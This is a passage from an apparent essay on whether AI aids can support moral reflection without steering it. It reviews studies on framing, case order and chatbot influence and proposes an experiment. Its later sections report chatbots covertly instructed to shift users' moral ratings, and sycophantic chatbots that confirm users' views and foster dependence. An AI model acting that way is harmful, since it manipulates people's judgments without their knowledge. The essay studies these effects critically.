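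The script's last question is also a useful test because it invites the model to give a verdict. The top score on the neutrality scale went to a model that declined and turned the question back to the user's own values. An aid for the daughter would need to be able to do the same when she got tired and asked it to just tell her what to do.

CONSIDER, a prototype that Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, is an aid for people who want to examine their views on divisive subjects such as abortion. It has five stages:

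1. The user picks a topic and narrows it to a concrete question.
2. A model asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, and writes a summary for her to confirm or correct.
3. A second model uses the summary to draw up an opposing set of values.
4. A third model argues with her from that position, while also asking her to clarify her reasons.
5. Other models analyse the conversation, including where the two sides agreed and how far she acknowledged uncertainty.

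The designers fix the opposing position before the argument starts because a model might otherwise drift towards the user's language and assumptions. This should also limit the effect of how she words each reply, but it can't remove the effect of her original description, because the opposing position is built on a summary of it.

Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER for a seminar in February 2026, and their discussion produced a list of risks. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues haven't yet tested whether CONSIDER improves anyone's reflection. The fifth stage does assess the user's side of the conversation, but a language model makes the assessment, and the researchers report no scores.

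They also explain why such a test is hard to design. Some earlier chatbot studies counted movement towards the middle of a scale as a success. A person who moves from 7 to 4 may have reconsidered her view, but she may also have tired of arguing or deferred to the machine. A better way to test the daughter's session would be to ask her to explain what changed her mind. Researchers could also check a few weeks later, without the model, whether she still gave compatible answers to both questions about her father.

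### Does choosing the questions bring the verdict back?

An aid still has to make some judgments. In the invented session, the model had to choose the fortnight in the care home, from all the cases it could have described, as a good test of the daughter's principle. If a model makes such choices badly, or makes them differently depending on her wording, its questions seem to have the same faults as the oracle's verdicts.

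The existing proposals give this objection some support. SocrAI would judge whether the user's answers were rigorous enough. *AI Moral Enhancement* notes that Lara and Deckers also want their assistant to evaluate whether a judgment is ethically plausible, which starts to bring in moral content. Calling the daughter's view implausible isn't very different from calling it wrong. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues worry that the opposing views a model offers may appear diverse but come from a narrow range of moral outlooks.

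An adviser that relied entirely on the user's own principles wouldn't solve the problem. Galatolo and colleagues warn that it may become an echo chamber, and that any limit on the principles it accepts is already a moral position. An aid that picked its cases at random would be neutral, but most of the cases would be useless.

The best reply is that, although the aid makes judgments, the daughter can reject a bad suggestion more easily than she can check a verdict. To check whether it would be wrong to move her father, she would have to do the reflection that the verdict was supposed to replace. She can check a counterexample by deciding whether one case counts against her principle, which takes only a minute even if the case turns out to be irrelevant.

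An aid can therefore fail much more often than an oracle and still be worth using. An oracle that got only one yes-or-no question in five right would be less accurate than a coin toss. But suppose each counterexample has a one-in-five chance, independent of the others, of showing the daughter something she had missed. If she reads five, the chance that at least one helps is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

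The reply is weaker for factual claims. She can tell by thinking whether a case changes her mind, but if the model claims that most people with dementia settle into a care home within a month, she can't check that by thinking. Lara would let users stop the conversation at any time and ask where the information came from. That helps if the source is real and she has the energy to read it.

The daughter also has to be willing to reject what the model suggests. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues describe a risk of "belief offloading", in which people who repeatedly see an AI put their values into words start to adopt its vocabulary in place of their own. They acknowledge that asking the user to confirm each summary is only a partial safeguard. If the model's summary ranked safety above all her other values, she might agree because it sounded sensible and it was late. She would be less likely to agree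 if the model asked her to write her own summary first.

She also can't reject a consideration that never comes up. Merging the lists from two wordings recovers whatever only one of them left out, but not an option missing from both. If neither list includes her brother moving in with their father, she may examine everything else carefully and still not notice the omission, though her sister would probably mention it.

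## Would a framing-sensitive aid steer the reflection it is meant to help?

In the invented session about the care home, the model gave the daughter no instructions. But it chose to raise the fortnight in the care home before the house her father no longer recognised. With other cases, or the same cases in the other order, she might have reached a different conclusion.

### Framing without a verdict

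The order of cases can matter because people's answer to one affects how they approach the next. Even professional philosophers judge trolley cases differently depending on which they read first, and *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) calls order effects well established in moral psychology. If the model had started with the unrecognised house, the daughter might have decided straight away that her promise no longer counted for much. She might then have noticed mainly that her father had coped during his fortnight in the care home.

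The wording of a principle can also influence the result. She settled on the principle that he should live where he feels at home unless the danger is serious. The model could have offered her another, that he should live where he is safe unless he would be very unhappy there. Both take account of his safety and his comfort, and she might accept either if she saw only that one. But if the danger at home is moderate and he would be moderately unhappy in the care home, she would keep him at home under the first principle and move him under the second.

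An aid also influences her through the comparisons it draws. The care home looks bleak compared with her father's house as it was five years ago, but quite homely compared with a hospital ward. If the aid praises her first thought and asks her to say more about it, she will also spend longer on that thought than on the others.

Every aid, framing-sensitive or not, has to make choices like these. An aid that always began with the promise would bias every session in the same direction, and she could correct for that, as she can with a sister who always brings up the promise. A framing-sensitive aid might bring up the promise when she asks about moving her father and dwell on falls when she asks about *not* moving him. She could hardly correct for that, because the bias would change with her wording.

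### Seeing both at once

An obvious remedy is to show her the alternatives together. But judging things together changes people's moral judgments in its own way. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, report six studies with 719 participants. They compared killing one person directly to save many others with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People who judged the acts separately rated the direct killing as worse, while people who judged them together ranked them the other way round. An earlier poster on the project, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023), gives the average ratings from an experiment with 305 people, where a higher number means more morally right:

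| How people judged the acts | Killing one directly to save 100 | Killing one indirectly to save 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apart | 0.13 | 1.32 |
| Together | 0.59 | 0.50 |

People judged the two acts almost equal when they considered them together, so this experiment is stronger evidence that the gap closed than that it reversed. The published paper reports the reversal both between separate groups and within the same people.

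The type of question also mattered. In another experiment on the poster, 134 students came to the laboratory twice, about two weeks apart. They favoured the direct killing that saved 100 in 53% of pairs when they chose between the acts or rated them. When they filled in the number of lives that would make the two acts equally right, their answers implied that preference in 86% of pairs. So the daughter may give a different answer if the aid asks how much risk would justify a move than if it asks which option is better.

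In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues (2017) found what looks like an even bigger reversal with trolley problems. In one group, 75.5% would divert a boxcar towards one person to save three. In another, 41% would drop a person in front of a boxcar to save five. A third group saw both situations and could act in at most one. Only 18.1% chose to divert the boxcar, 45% chose to drop the person and 37.2% did nothing.

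Some of this fall could have happened without anyone changing their mind, because a person who would do either act when it is the only option might sensibly choose the one that saves more lives when she can't do both. But at least 34.5% of people (75.5% minus 41%) would apparently divert the boxcar and not drop the person, and they should still have chosen to divert it if their judgments hadn't changed. The comparison therefore seems to have changed some people's judgments, though by much less than the fall from 75.5% to 18.1% suggests.

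A study of medical ethics comes closer to the daughter's problem. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) asked people to rate pairs of cancer treatment programmes, in which one programme saved more patients and the other spared them an unpleasant symptom. People who saw them on separate pages rated the two kinds about equally, but people who saw both on the same page preferred the one that saved more lives. With eczema as the symptom, for example, the average ratings were 5.88 and 5.86 on separate pages, and 6.73 and 5.27 on the same page. Only 126 of the 249 participants passed the comprehension check, though the results were much the same with everyone included.

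A common explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate without a comparison. The daughter knows what it would mean for her father to lose his familiar rooms, but she may not know whether one serious fall a year per ten residents is a lot. Seeing the figure for people living at home helps her judge that, so putting the options side by side could make safety count for more in her decision.

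That might be an improvement, since Barak-Corren and colleagues suggest that comparison encourages people to look for a principle they can state and would endorse on reflection. But her father will live in only one of the two places, and a difference that stands out on a screen may matter little to him from day to day.

These experiments compared different acts or treatments, not equivalent framings. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) is more relevant because it tested pairs of morally equivalent cases. Its main experiment had 1,313 participants, whose first answers were inconsistent in 62% of pairs. When they answered again, their inconsistency score fell by an average of 23% if they saw the cases on separate screens and by 38% if they saw them together. Also asking people to check their own consistency brought the reduction to 48%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

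So showing the daughter both framings is a good way to help her notice and resolve a conflict. But these scores measure how far apart people's answers were, not which answer they gave up. If the display made one of her answers easier to defend, it could steer her towards that answer while making her more consistent.

### How inconsistent advice moved people

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) reported the first well-known experiment on chatbots and moral judgment in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it in several wordings whether to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They showed one of its answers to each of 1,851 Americans, who then judged a trolley problem. They analysed the responses of the 767 who could later identify both the advice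 and its source.

The advice made a large difference when the problem was whether to push a stranger off a bridge. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), the same researchers give the percentages and report a follow-up with 1,269 people, in which they removed the arguments from some of the answers. The table shows how many people said that pushing the stranger was right:

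| Experiment | Stated source | Advice included an argument? | Advised for the sacrifice | Advised against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | ChatGPT | Yes | 63% | 25% |
| First | Moral advisor | Yes | 72% | 17% |
| Follow-up | ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| Follow-up | ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Follow-up | Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Follow-up | Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

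Removing the argument made no significant difference to the advice's influence. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma. This is mildly good news for an aid that doesn't recommend anything, because it should have less influence if most of the influence comes from the recommendation. But the follow-up had no group that read an argument without a recommendation, so it didn't measure how much influence an argument has on its own.

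*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) also found that ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as expert advice did, although some decisions, especially those based on negative emotions, were resistant. People who were more afraid of being wrong were more easily influenced, which is a concern if exhausted carers are among those who ask an AI for advice.

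Modern chatbots may not give the advice that Krügel and colleagues collected. They note that ChatGPT had already stopped taking sides on the trolley problem when they wrote up the follow-up. Their most lasting finding is about the people who read the advice. In the first experiment, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it, yet the judgments they said they would have made still differed according to which advice they had read.

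### A chatbot with instructions to persuade

A chatbot's influence can outlast the conversation. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After four of the ratings, participants discussed the act for five minutes with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating. It argued for leniency if they had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. After the other four, they chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

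These are the average ratings from the 26 people who had experienced both kinds of persuasion and completed the follow-up:

| Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | About two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More lenient | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Stricter | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Small talk | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

For leniency, Teng and colleagues could also use all 47 people who completed the follow-up, and the average fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81.

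These are small groups, and the chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they were likely to drift anyway. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give one closer to the average next time. The small-talk average mixes high and low ratings, so it could stay flat even if both were drifting toward the middle. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this explanation out.

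A different limit matters more for the daughter. The study compared the chatbot with one that made small talk, not one that held a balanced conversation about the same act, so some of the change might have come from thinking about the act for five minutes. The chatbot was also trying to change people's minds, which an aid is supposed to avoid. Participants found it about as likeable and convincing as the small-talk chatbot, and Teng and colleagues infer that participants didn't notice the attempt. That is weak evidence, because someone can notice an attempt at persuasion and find it unconvincing.

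### Steering without trying to

Chatbots can steer people without being told to persuade them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers using examples from a chatbot. The rule was that the numbers were even. An unmodified chatbot had the same effect as one told to give examples that confirmed the participant's guess. People who instead saw random even numbers discovered the rule nearly five times as often.

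A simplified version shows why helpful-looking examples can mislead even a careful reasoner. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 20, and a participant thinks the rule is equally likely to be "multiples of four" or "even numbers". The true rule is "even numbers". There are five multiples of four and ten even numbers, so if she assumes that the examples come at random from the true rule, any given multiple of four is twice as likely under "multiples of four" (1/5 against 1/10). After she sees three multiples of four, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the wrong rule. Three random even numbers would have had a 7-in-8 chance of including one that ruled out "multiples of four".

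An aid can make the same mistake with moral cases, even though moral principles don't have a hidden answer of this kind. If the daughter believes that harm she causes is worse than harm she allows, a model could easily produce five cases that fit. She would become more confident in the principle without considering the fortnight in the care home, which made her give it up.

Ordinary chatbots may often agree with their users. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured a baseline chatbot's first replies to people facing 30 decisions. In 24 of them, the chatbot gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and in 2 it gave more against. Such agreement can change how people see their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot, which sided with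 them, or a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship. If the daughter arrived annoyed with her brother, an agreeable aid could leave her less inclined to ask for his help.

None of these experiments tested an aid that offered balanced moral cases and withheld its opinion. They show that selection and agreement can influence people, but not how much a well-designed aid would influence them.

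### When influence helps

Human advisers also steer people's reflection. The daughter's sister decides which memories to bring up, and in Krügel and colleagues' experiments, people followed advice about as readily when they thought it came from a moral advisor as when they knew it came from an AI. If reflection had to be free of outside influence, people couldn't reflect with a friend's help.

We also have good reason to let other people examine our moral views. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people were more likely to recognise inconsistency in others' judgments than in their own. According to an LSE article on the research (2025), the researchers conclude that we should ask others for this scrutiny. A model could do some of this, as long as it leaves the daughter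 to decide how to resolve the conflicts it finds.

Influence supports her reflection when it gives her a consideration she would still count as a reason after learning how it reached her. If the model points out that her father may not recognise the house in a year, and this changes her mind, it doesn't matter much why the model raised it. But if she favours the move only because the cases about falls came first, their order has replaced part of her reflection, since she wouldn't accept that order as a reason.

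She may find it hard to tell which has happened. She could give a good reason for her conclusion either way, and most people in Krügel and colleagues' first experiment thought the advice had made no difference. To find out how much an aid steers people, researchers have to compare people who had different sessions.

### Safeguards and their costs

Several precautions could reduce the steering, but each has a cost:

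| Safeguard | What it could prevent | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The daughter commits to a judgment first | Mistaking the aid's view for the one she started with | She may cling to a hasty answer |
| The aid varies the order of cases | One order shaping every session | More time, and she can't see a case for the first time twice |
| Several models suggest cases | One model's habits setting the agenda | More to read, and the models may overlook the same things |
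| The aid discloses its choices | Selection that she can't see | More to read, and she may distrust good suggestions |
| She answers again later without the model | Conclusions that fade after the conversation | Delay, and some influence may last |

Committing first works better if she writes her judgment down and keeps it from the model, because an agreeable model could otherwise just side with her. It also helps to record how sure she is, so that she doesn't feel obliged to defend a guess.

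Varying the order of the cases between users keeps them from all being steered the same way, but it doesn't protect any one user, because each still sees a single order. To protect the daughter, the model would have to return to the early cases after she had seen the later ones and ask whether she would now answer differently.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a general warning is a sufficient safeguard. In the study, 2,610 people talked to a chatbot that took their side in a real conflict. A banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less, but didn't significantly reduce how right they felt or increase their willingness to make amends. The margins of error allow for a small benefit but not a large one.

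An aid could disclose something more specific that she could act on, for instance that it had shown her four cases about danger and one about losing a home, and which cases it had left out. But disclosure may also lead people to discount suggestions because of their source. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found that people agreed less with moral judgments they believed an AI had written, whoever had written them. However, participants were guessing at the source, so some may have attributed a judgment to an AI because they already disagreed with it.

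Waiting a few weeks is worthwhile, but an unchanged answer doesn't prove that she reached it well, since the shifts in Teng and colleagues' experiment lasted at least two weeks. A changed answer doesn't prove much either, because people reverse some moral judgments within a week even when nobody has tried to influence them.

### A proposed test

The following is a proposal for an experiment. Researchers would recruit about 800 people who expect to decide on a parent's care within the next year but not within the next few weeks. Each would first write down a private judgment. All of them would then work through the same cases and facts with an aid, but the researchers would randomise two things:

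- **Order:** cases about danger at home come first, or cases about losing a home do.
- **Wording:** the aid suggests "where he feels at home unless the danger is serious", or "where he is safe unless he would be very unhappy".

With 400 people seeing each order, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference in the share who favour the care home. Another group would spend the same time thinking with only a list of the facts.

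Four weeks later, everyone would answer again without the model. The researchers would then explain how they had arranged the session, show each person the other arrangement, and ask whether they still endorsed their conclusion. Some people will lose confidence in any conclusion once they hear that someone arranged the material. The researchers should therefore also tell the facts-only group how they ordered its list, and use the share of that group who withdraw their conclusions as a baseline.

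| Difference between arrangements | After the explanation | What it would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | Most people still endorse their conclusion | Counts for the aid |
| Large | Many withdraw their endorsement | Counts against it: people reject what moved them |
| Large | Most still endorse their conclusion | Unclear |
| Small | Many withdraw their endorsement | Little steering by arrangement, but fragile conclusions |

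As with any comparison between groups, the difference gives only the minimum amount of steering. Showing that the aid steers people very little wouldn't be enough to recommend it, since an aid with no effect would also pass that test. The aid's users should also do better than the facts-only group at something worthwhile, such as giving compatible answers to both versions of the question.

In the unclear case, the researchers could ask people whether they would also be content with the other option. If most say yes, the order may have helped them choose between options their values didn't rank, which isn't a mistake. But if each group insists that its own conclusion is clearly right, many people have probably adopted the session's slant as their own view, and that should count against the aid.

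In the first stage, the researchers would choose the cases and their order. In a second stage, the model would choose the cases, and the researchers would randomise only whether the user's opening question asks about moving the parent or about not moving them. This would measure the harm done by the model's own framing sensitivity. If the fixed orders shifted people's conclusions by 15 points but the opening questions shifted them by only 2, the daughter would have little reason to worry about how she worded her question, and more reason to ask who set the order the aid usually follows.
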